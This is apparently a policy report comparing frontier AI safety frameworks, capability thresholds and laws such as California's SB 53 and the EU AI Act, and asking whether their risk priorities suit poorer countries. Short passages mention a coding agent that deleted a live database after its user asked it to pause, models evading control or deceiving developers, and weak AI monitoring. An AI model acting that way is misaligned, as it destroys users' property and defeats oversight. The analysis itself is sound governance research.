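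| Biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic training in making a weapon that could do catastrophic damage; a separate threshold for novel weapons | Meaningful help to novices with known threats (High) or to experts with highly dangerous new ones (Critical) | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Model could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Model is worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher (High), or does a generation's progress in a fifth of the time (Critical) | AI progress speeds up substantially, or a model could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost |
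| Who changes the framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves | Safety Advisory Group recommends updates | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |

The biological thresholds look alike, but the companies could reach different answers about the same model without misreading their own rules, because each threshold depends on an adjective that the company has to interpret: "significant", "meaningful" or "severe". Suppose a trial shows that a model raises a biology graduate's chance of making a certain toxin from 5% to 10%. OpenAI could reasonably call that doubling meaningful. Anthropic could decide that the toxin would kill too few people to count as catastrophic, and Google DeepMind would have to estimate how many attacks would follow.

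A company can also restrict a model's release without having set a threshold. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but in April 2026 the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

The frameworks differ more in what a company has promised to do after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tie release to a finding that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic used to go further. In the first version of its policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this promise with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry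 but will not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer, and if the careful ones stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company can make it, and if they all do, none has to stop. Anthropic did retain some conditional commitments. If it builds a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to doing so, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control.

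OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take into account what their competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one, but OpenAI's framework sets stricter conditions than that suggests. OpenAI must confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can consider the fact that similar models with few protections are already available. All three frameworks therefore allow developers to weaken safeguards if a competitor is careless, and a country that hosts none of these companies has little influence over any of them.

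### Who writes the thresholds and who can change them

Company staff write the frameworks. Google DeepMind (2025) credited an earlier version of its framework to Lewis Ho, Celine Smith and other colleagues, and acknowledged that questions such as where to set the thresholds would need "the input of broader society, including governments". OpenAI takes advice "where appropriate" from academics, other experts and industry bodies. The only government it names as a source of advice is the US government, along with unspecified "partners".

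None of the companies gives a foreign government or an independent regulator a vote on its thresholds. Anthropic has the most formal check, as its board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to protect its public mission, before approving a change. Google DeepMind covers its internal governance in a single paragraph that names no committee or official. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, calls this part "thin" and objects to the company's reliance on internal judgement. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team responsible for this work in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

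The companies often use their power to make changes. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision added "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Anthropic has issued five versions in 2026. Most of its changes since February have been small, but it has twice reworked its threshold for automated AI research, for reasons that show how hard these definitions are to write.

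Part of that threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In April Anthropic clarified that this means AI itself improving twice as fast, not its researchers becoming twice as productive, which the February text had left unclear. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18. In July Anthropic addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research, but a shortage of chips or another constraint keeps the overall rate of progress unchanged. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wanted to catch the start of runaway acceleration.

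That reading is defensible, but it sets a demanding test as models get closer to meeting it. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its AI-research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. OpenAI likewise began its rewrite when a model was nearing the Critical level. Both companies may simply have found problems with their definitions when they first had to apply them. But a company responding to commercial pressure would behave in much the same way, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

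### How company practice became shared practice

Governments endorsed the companies' approach at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish a safety framework before the next summit. CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals from a European think tank, notes that governments also recognised that they had a role in identifying the thresholds at which risks would be severe. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to this. By February 2025 several developers had published thresholds, while governments were still discussing whether shared thresholds would be useful.

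Some signatories came from outside the frontier countries, including G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France and Cohere from Canada. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, later listed twelve published frameworks, including those of G42, Naver and Cohere. Capability thresholds come first in METR's list of the elements these frameworks share, so the pattern that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set had spread well beyond those three companies.

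G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, from February 2025, shows what adopting the pattern involves for a developer behind the frontier. Its first thresholds covered biological threats and offensive hacking, which the American companies had already chosen. If a G42 model does worse on public tests than another company's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This shortcut is sensible because it saves a great deal of testing, but it makes G42's decision depend on somebody else's evaluation.

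In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a prominent Chinese framework. It uses "red lines" for risks that developers must not accept and "yellow lines" for early warnings that a model is approaching one. Its assessment of how dangerous an ability is also takes into account who might exploit it and where the model will operate, which partly addresses the Forum's concern about ignoring context. It covers subjects familiar from other frameworks, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of human control, probably both because these are the most serious dangers and because their writers had read the same frameworks.

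The Frontier Model Forum has tried to bring its members' thresholds closer together. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an "emerging industry consensus" on the main thresholds for cyberattack. A common standard would make companies easier to compare, but this one is drawn from discussions among experts at the Forum's own member firms.

Lawmakers then turned the voluntary practice into a duty. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The state laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework. In Europe, developers can show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act by following the EU Code of Practice, which also calls for a framework. None of these texts sets capability thresholds. California requires a developer to define its own thresholds, publish them,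 keep to them and publish a justification for any material change, so a company with lenient thresholds can comply as fully as one with strict thresholds.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published one document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the requirements of both California and the EU Code, and kept its separate Preparedness Framework for its wider internal practices. Where legal requirements differ from its policy, Anthropic also addresses them in separate documents. This split may matter a good deal, because a promise that a company makes only in its voluntary framework is probably harder for a regulator to enforce than one in a document it publishes to comply with the law.

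Regulators who require a company to have a framework can evidently influence what it covers, even when they leave the thresholds to the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, although the company had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

### Who should decide how safe is safe enough

In February 2025 the OECD and the UK's AI safety institute brought developers, officials and independent experts together in Paris to discuss thresholds, at an event linked to the AI Action Summit. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, chaired the panels. Participants concluded that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, and therefore involves many value judgements. They added that a precise number can hide these judgements. A limit of one death in a million, for example, looks scientific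 but depends on someone's decision that this risk is acceptable.

The Forum thinks risk thresholds should follow a "multilateral discussion" because they involve difficult trade-offs. Capability thresholds involve the same trade-offs, but less visibly. OpenAI chose which disasters deserve its strictest procedure when it counted only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of five billion dollars would ruin many small countries but fall far below OpenAI's financial threshold.

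Participants in Paris also warned against groupthink. They observed that developers tend to set thresholds for the same few dangers, and that people with other expertise or values might prioritise different ones. They wanted governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public to take part continuously. The session itself fell short of this, as its programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists only panellists from organisations based in Europe or the United States. The panellists included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the Frontier Model Forum, and none represented a government in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

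Some participants challenged the idea that AI is too new for numerical risk limits, pointing out that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. CFG similarly argues that governments should adopt rough international thresholds now and refine them later, as experts did in radiology and food safety when data was scarce.

### Companies as their own examiners

One objection to the present system is that the developer that profits from releasing a model also writes the threshold, designs the test and interprets the result. Each of these tasks leaves room for judgement, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on its models has a strong interest in reaching a result that allows release.

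Developers can reply that nobody else can do the work. They have the model months before outsiders do, including versions that don't refuse requests. They know how they trained it and what it does when their own staff use it every day. Some tests also involve information that would be dangerous to publish. A ministry that wrote its own threshold without this knowledge might easily choose one that is impossible to measure, or ban a harmless ability.

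The Astra case gives the companies some support. OpenAI declared that its own model had crossed the threshold when it could have argued otherwise, delayed the release and paid for expensive monitoring. But cyberattack may be an unusually favourable case, because it is clear whether an attack on a browser has worked, and defenders will buy a model that finds flaws. A company has much less incentive to admit that its model could help terrorists or deceive its makers.

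Outsiders can do a good part of the work when a company gives them access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. In a May review, METR (2026) also examined the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report, which sets out the company's evidence about how dangerous its models are. METR expected Anthropic to make the revisions to the public text that the review anticipated.

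Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, shows how much room for judgement a company's own assessment leaves. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend.

Both sides can cite this report. The developer raised its own rating when it could have defended the old one, which suggests that it cared about more than appearances. But if the same evidence fits both ratings, someone has to choose between them, and in this case the developer made that choice.

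METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official in a country without a frontier developer who read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression of that monitoring.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the Trust's approval, and they must not have a financial interest in the company. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally still decide whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them, and Google DeepMind does so "as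 appropriate".

The companies' knowledge is a good reason for them to help design and run the tests, but a much weaker reason for them to choose the threshold and judge the result, since an outside body could do both if it had the right to see the evidence. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

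## Which harms count as frontier risks

A developer writes capability thresholds only for the harms it has decided to track. Four harms appear repeatedly: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control (a model acting against its developer's or user's wishes in ways they can't stop) and large-scale manipulation of what people believe or do. American, European and Chinese documents all include the first three, but they differ over manipulation and much more over what else belongs on the list.

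### Who lists what

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) surveyed the safety frameworks of the Forum's six members and found an emerging consensus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and "advanced autonomous behavior". The last covers models that pursue aims in conflict with human intentions and models that improve themselves faster than people can respond. Every member's framework included at least two of the three categories. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* now includes all three, though it limits the weapons category to chemical and biological weapons.

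Developers differ on whether to include manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in April 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that in September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes settings. The EU Code of Practice names harmful manipulation alongside the other three risks, as does the document OpenAI wrote for regulators. The Code also tells developers to look for further systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

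California's SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

China's main list is far longer. A national standards committee, TC260, has published a version each year since 2024 under the direction of the country's internet regulator. The 2025 version had nearly thirty risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). They included terrorists' access to weapons knowledge, loss of human control, and falling demand for labour. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in use, and secondary effects on society. It includes biased algorithms and invented answers, and has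 separate headings for AI agents and robots. It also includes a risk that appears on no American list, that countries will use export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services.

The Chinese framework is guidance and carries no penalties, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on state television (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026), called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for standards within four months of the framework's first version.

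A fifth approach comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. It defines frontier AI by capability alone, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute", and includes specialised models, agents and robots as well as general-purpose models. The report covers five areas of risk, excluding military uses, and ranks situations by urgency and potential consequences. It ranks crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing problems today, and calls for safeguards against catastrophic risks before release because the damage would be hard to reverse.

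| List | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if no human is supervising | Yes | No | Violent crime, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Further systemic risks that the developer identifies |
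| TC260, 2025 and 2026 versions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within broader controls on content | Bias, jobs, supply cut-offs and many more |
| World Internet Conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as false or misleading information | Fraud, failures in critical systems, effects on work and education |

Some researchers who study frontier risk also go beyond the short list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists worsening inequality from biased outputs as a safety risk of frontier AI, alongside cyberattacks.

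### How far the major powers agree

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the major powers are converging on "four risks nobody disputes": cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. As evidence, it cites laws and frameworks from several countries and a May 2026 statement by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

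The documents support this claim for three of the four. The article describes loss of control as the most debated, but manipulation has less support in the documents, since neither California nor the Forum includes it. Governments that do include it may also mean different things. Sheehan and Singer point out that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content. A Chinese regulator and a European one could therefore both promise to fight manipulation and then disagree about almost every example.

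Governments can also agree more easily that a harm belongs on a list than that the list is complete. China has accepted the American companies' main concerns and added two dozen of its own. That overlap is a good basis for a joint project on biological weapons, but it does little to show that other governments think four risks are enough.

### What the Forum's criteria exclude

The Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier safety framework:

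- The model adds risk beyond existing tools such as search engines.
- The harm could be severe and large in scale, with economic damage in the "tens of billions of dollars".
- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, with little warning.

A model that helps an amateur make a pathogen meets all four tests, but the recent fall in youth employment in South Korea would fail the fourth. According to Bank of Korea figures reported by World Internet Conference, employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not isolate AI's share of the decline. But even if AI had caused all of it, and the losses ran to tens of billions of dollars, the damage built up over four years in public statistics.

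Telephone fraud with cloned voices does not count as a frontier risk because criminals can already buy tools for it, so a new frontier model may add little, and because each victim loses thousands of dollars, not billions. A biased system for approving loans is excluded because its harm is too small in scale, unless its effects are added up across a whole population.

The Forum acknowledges a weakness in the test of added risk, which it calls "risk creep". If each developer compares its model with what is already on the market, ten models in a row can each add a little danger without any of them failing the test. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, avoids this but penalises a careful company when its rivals move ahead. In 2025 the Forum's members used a mixture of the two baselines.

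The criteria are sensible reasons for stopping a product launch. But the Forum drew them from frameworks its members had already written, so they are more useful for explaining the companies' choices than for testing them. A small country's finance ministry, starting from the harms the country was least able to withstand, might well have kept the first and third criteria and rewritten the second.

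### How the laws define catastrophe

SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The second is more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". Either must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

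- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
- With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts under the law only if it involves both the specified damage and one of the three specified behaviours. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists these as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. A chatbot that gave 60 people fatally bad medical advice would not qualify, because bad advice is not one of the three behaviours. Neither would a cyberattack that a human hacker supervised throughout, however much damage it caused.

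An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and referred to damage to "rights in money or property", according to the California State Assembly. The final text halved that threshold and refers only to property, "tangible or intangible". New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same figures of fifty people and one billion dollars, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Before the amendment, New York's bill had a stricter test of causation, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

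Emergency planners use other definitions, two of which the Forum cites as precedents. The UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. FEMA, the US disaster agency, gives no number but refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption" with severe effects in areas such as the population, the economy or the work of government.

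The EU's AI Act uses a much wider term, "serious incident". Under Article 3, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to a person's health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death meets this definition, which sets no minimum loss.

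Comparing the EU's "serious incident" directly with California's "catastrophic risk" exaggerates the difference, because large developers must assess catastrophic risks in advance but report serious incidents afterwards. The American counterpart to a serious incident is the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to California within 15 days. That term covers any death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its parameters. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. California can therefore be nearly as demanding as the EU on physical injury, provided the model was stolen, tampered with or out of control. The gap is much wider for financial loss, which California requires developers to report only when the damage exceeds a billion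 dollars or the incident qualifies on other grounds.

### A billion dollars in two economies

The United States has an annual GDP of a little over $30 trillion, so it produces a billion dollars of output about every 17 minutes. Malawi's GDP is between $11 billion and $15 billion, depending on the year and the exchange rate, so Malawi takes roughly a month to produce the same amount.

The same loss is about 0.003% of American GDP and 7% to 9% of Malawi's, a difference of more than two thousand to one. A loss of 7% to 9% of American GDP would be at least $2 trillion. GDP is only a rough guide to how well each country could absorb the loss, because it measures a year's income and not the value of what a country owns, but a more careful measure would hardly close a gap this large.

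### A $200 million payment failure

Suppose almost everyone in a country the size of Malawi pays through one mobile-money network, and a frontier model is involved in shutting it down for a week. Shops can't sell, employers can't pay wages and food rots at the market. The loss is $200 million, or between 1.3% and 1.8% of GDP. The same share of US GDP would be over $400 billion, enough to meet even OpenAI's standard for severe harm, which starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

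| Definition | Minimum financial loss | Would the failure count? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | Over $1 billion | No |
| California: critical safety incident | Over $1 billion, unless it qualifies on other grounds | Only if, for example, an out-of-control model injured someone |
| Frontier Model Forum | Tens of billions of dollars | No |
| OpenAI: severe harm | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
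| UK National Risk Register | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
| FEMA: catastrophic incident | None | Possibly, if judged against the country's own economy |
| EU: serious incident | None | Probably, if it harmed property or led to a death |
| TC260 and World Internet Conference | None | Yes, as a cyberattack or a critical-system failure |

Even a $2 billion loss might not qualify in California, because a lawyer for the developer could argue that most of it was lost trade and not "damage to, or loss of, property". Stolen balances would count as property, but lost sales probably would not. The discarded wording about rights in money might have made the victims' case easier.

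The cause also matters, because the second behaviour on California's list covers an attack on the network by an unsupervised agent but not one in which criminals directed the model at every step. Accidents are the hardest to classify. World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. If the database had belonged to the payment network, a court could decide either way on whether ignoring that request amounts to "evading the control" of a user.

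Under the EU definition, a disruption to critical infrastructure must be "irreversible" to count. A payment network is clearly critical infrastructure, but an outage that ends after a week would not meet that test. The incident would have to qualify through harm to property or a death, though the link can be indirect, for example if a patient died because their family couldn't pay for medicine.

The two documents without legal force have the definitions that most clearly cover the failure. Among the binding definitions, only the EU's is likely to cover it, and the EU would then require a report after the failure had occurred.

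Safeguards against larger attacks may also prevent attacks too small to count as frontier risks. A model that can break into a payment network in Malawi can probably break into one in Ohio, so a developer assessing billion-dollar risks has reason to restrict that ability for everyone. This protection has a gap where a country relies on old or locally written software that no large economy uses, because tests designed around American or European targets would not cover that software's weaknesses.

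### Whether harm abroad counts

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no territorial limit, so on its plain wording 51 deaths in Lilongwe count the same as 51 in Los Angeles. According to *New York RAISE Act Amendments* on AI Law Wiki, an unofficial reference site, New York's act covers only activity within the state, while California's may reach further. New York's limit appears to concern the developer and its model, not the victims, and the leading models are all on sale in the state.

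The EU's geographical limits are stricter for risks than for incidents. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", so a danger confined to southern Africa would be unlikely to qualify. The definition of a serious incident has no such phrase, so a death abroad arguably counts, although the part about fundamental rights refers only to obligations under EU law. The Forum and OpenAI put no geographical limit on the harms they consider.

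Two features of the American definition still put people abroad at a disadvantage. First, it excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". If an American agency lawfully used a frontier model to disable a foreign port, the risk would not count as catastrophic under California's law, whatever the damage. Second, it measures damage in dollars. Destroying 10,000 homes would do several billion dollars of damage in California and a small fraction of that in Malawi, though as many families would be homeless. The casualty threshold doesn't have this problem, because a casualty counts the same in every country.

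### The case for a narrow list

Frontier safety frameworks involve drastic measures, such as halting training or withholding a finished model. The Forum argues that ranking risks by severity lets companies direct their effort in proportion, and notes that many developers have separate policies for other harms. A safety team that had to use the same procedure for a biased hiring tool and a new pathogen would either put far too much effort into the hiring tool or handle the pathogen badly. Most countries also have some law on fraud, discrimination or privacy, but very few have one on machines that escape human control.

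A short list also makes agreement between rivals easier. The United States and China both want to keep nerve gas from terrorists, but they will not soon agree on what counts as misinformation. GCSP points to civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with narrow, practical measures and built larger institutions later. Sundeep Waslekar is president of the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that has proposed a global compact on extreme AI risks. He wants thresholds to address only the four agreed dangers because rivals could accept them more easily.

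Limits based on deaths and repair costs are also easier to enforce, because a court can measure these more easily than damage to public trust. SB 53 reduces this advantage by applying its figures to foreseeable risk. The developer has to estimate in advance whether an incident might kill 40 people or 60, and nobody can do that with much precision.

### The case against it

As the payment failure shows, a loss large enough to cause a national crisis in one country can be too small to count under another country's rules. Rules can also miss harm that accumulates. SB 53 counts single incidents, so a thousand separate attacks that each cost $10 million would do $10 billion of damage without any of them qualifying as catastrophic. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news, which the World Internet Conference cites, recorded about 2,700 in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025, and the 2026 count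 had passed the 2025 total by August. Some of the rise may reflect more reporting, but fraud and impersonation, which cause this kind of cumulative harm, are common in the records.

The short list also reflects who wrote it. Companies that make frontier models naturally worry about what those models might do, but countries that depend on them also have to worry about losing access to them, as users outside the United States did when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026. TC260 lists cut-offs as a risk because China has been subject to export controls. It also warns that uneven AI development will upset the balance between countries' cyber defences, a concern that many governments with no frontier developer could share.

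Legislators could reduce the problem of scale by measuring losses against the size of the affected economy. A threshold of 1% of GDP would cover the payment failure. It would also cover losses of under a million dollars in the smallest island states, so the rule would need a minimum in dollars too. Developers would have to consider conditions in nearly 200 countries, which would be a heavy burden if the rule determined whether a company may release a model, but a light one if it only determined what the company must report after an incident, when the affected country is already known.

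The arguments for a narrow list are therefore strong for rules about testing and release, but much weaker for rules about reporting. A company with only a few weeks to test a model before launch needs to focus, but that is a poor reason for leaving a $200 million failure unreported. The EU already treats testing and reporting differently, with a short list of named risks to assess and a wide definition of incidents to report. California and New York largely don't make this distinction for financial losses, because their reporting rules refer back to the same billion-dollar definition.

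## Whether these priorities suit countries that build no frontier models

A risk category is a kind of harm, and a risk priority is a ranking of harms that directs money, testing and diplomatic time. Two governments can use the same categories and still have different priorities. For example, if each has only three testers, one might assign them to biological weapons and the other to loan fraud.

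Bengio and colleagues narrowed the *International AI Safety Report* in 2026. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explained that careful analysis is most useful where the science is most uncertain, and that a new United Nations scientific panel would look at the wider concerns. The work that over 100 experts put into the report now goes to other risks, although nobody denied that biased or intrusive systems do harm.

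### Harms that people already feel

Some critics think attention to frontier risks comes at the expense of people already harmed by simpler AI systems. Gupta and Reddie (2026) make this argument in *The LLM Mirage* as part of a wider criticism of American security policy. They say officials wrongly assume that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it.

Gupta and Reddie first point to small, specialised systems that no compute threshold covers. Ukraine's military uses AI models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on modest chips. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Gupta and Reddie then argue that the tools that most threaten people in the Global South are also specialised. Governments in Africa, Southeast Asia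 and Latin America import surveillance systems, which can lead to automated over-policing, biometric exclusion (when people can't get a service because a scanner doesn't recognise them) and the suppression of dissent. Finally, they argue that controls on computing hold back local developers and leave their countries dependent on software from richer ones.

The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) that the growing number of high-level AI events had helped create a system that marginalises many developing countries' priorities.

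Gupta and Reddie's point about small systems is well supported. Their claims about the Global South are plausible, but they make them in a few paragraphs and rely on other people's research without measuring anything themselves. The claim about dependence also conflates chip quotas with compute thresholds. Chip quotas limit what a country can build. The US government announced such quotas for many countries in January 2025, but said within four months that it would withdraw them. The compute thresholds in California and the EU, by contrast, are far above the compute most local developers could use to train a model.

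Showing that officials neglect a harm also does not show that frontier risks are the reason. An American export official who stopped worrying about pathogens would not necessarily start worrying about facial recognition in Kampala. Gupta and Reddie do not want to ignore catastrophic misuse either. Their proposed definition of AI weaponization includes any system, whatever its size, that can design new pathogens or attack unknown software flaws.

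### Why weaker states might fear frontier models most

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) worry about many of the same harms but conclude in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that poorer countries should pay more attention to frontier AI. They define "highly capable AI" as systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work. They expect such systems to spread almost everywhere, as smartphones did, and to do the most damage where institutions are already weak.

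They describe six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, manipulation, deeper subordination to Western culture, and mass death caused by a system that pursues the wrong goals. In the economic case, companies in rich countries send telephone and IT support work to poorer countries because labour there is cheaper. If AI could do the work for less, the companies might automate it at home, and the poorer countries would lose jobs and export income.

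The paper then argues that governments can do little about these dangers at home, because users can get around a national block with a virtual private network and the data centres that run the models may be in another country. The paper, written in December 2024, says no regulator in the Global South was yet known to have investigated how its own society used AI. It therefore recommends that governments influence these systems while companies are still developing them, by appointing expert study groups and forming coalitions to press the companies and Western governments.

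The strength of this argument depends on the danger. It is probably strongest for biological weapons, since disease can cross any border. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that gaps in health care and biosecurity leave Global South countries particularly vulnerable to outbreaks, whether natural or man-made. The argument is weakest for human extinction, which would kill people in rich and poor countries alike. In that case, Abungu and colleagues appeal instead to the injustice of people dying because of a technology from which they had gained little.

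Their six dangers also fit poorly with the frontier companies' priorities. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy does not include lost export income, state repression or cultural subordination. A government that accepted the whole argument would have good reason to press developers about frontier models, but would ask them to rank the harms differently.

An earlier paper with the same first author sometimes fits the companies' list better. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome*, deal specifically with global catastrophe from misaligned AI. They take that risk as given and argue that countries such as India and Singapore could help reduce it, for example through rules for data centres on their territory. Their argument is about influence, and they don't show that weaker states would suffer most.

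### How exposure differs between countries

Bengio and colleagues caution that risks may take different forms across regions because adoption, infrastructure and institutions differ. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is far lower. Low use protects people from some harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice or an unhealthy attachment to an AI companion, but not from a cyberattack or a pathogen, which can reach a country where nobody uses AI.

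How well a country copes after an attack depends largely on the protections it already has. The report divides protective measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help people recover from it, or adapt society to the next one. For a biological attack, these include screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracing contacts, stockpiling vaccines and strengthening international rules. For a cyberattack, they include requiring a second proof of identity at login, isolating infected systems, restoring data from offline backups and reporting incidents.

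A developer's safeguards mainly help with resistance. If they fail, a hospital in Malawi needs its own backups, which better model testing in San Francisco does not provide. Many such local protections also help against ordinary criminals, so a government can justify buying them without first deciding how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Little of the money in AI goes to societal resilience. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI created a $2 million fund for societal resilience. Some pledges are much larger, but private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. There is little evidence yet on which protective measures work against AI risks, and a measure that works in one country may fail in another with different languages or infrastructure.

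### An African agenda for both kinds of harm

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) rejects the choice between present and future harms. The paper has 25 authors, most from African institutions. They include Cecil Abungu and Sumaya Nur Adan, who had both already written about catastrophic risk, so the sides in this dispute overlap.

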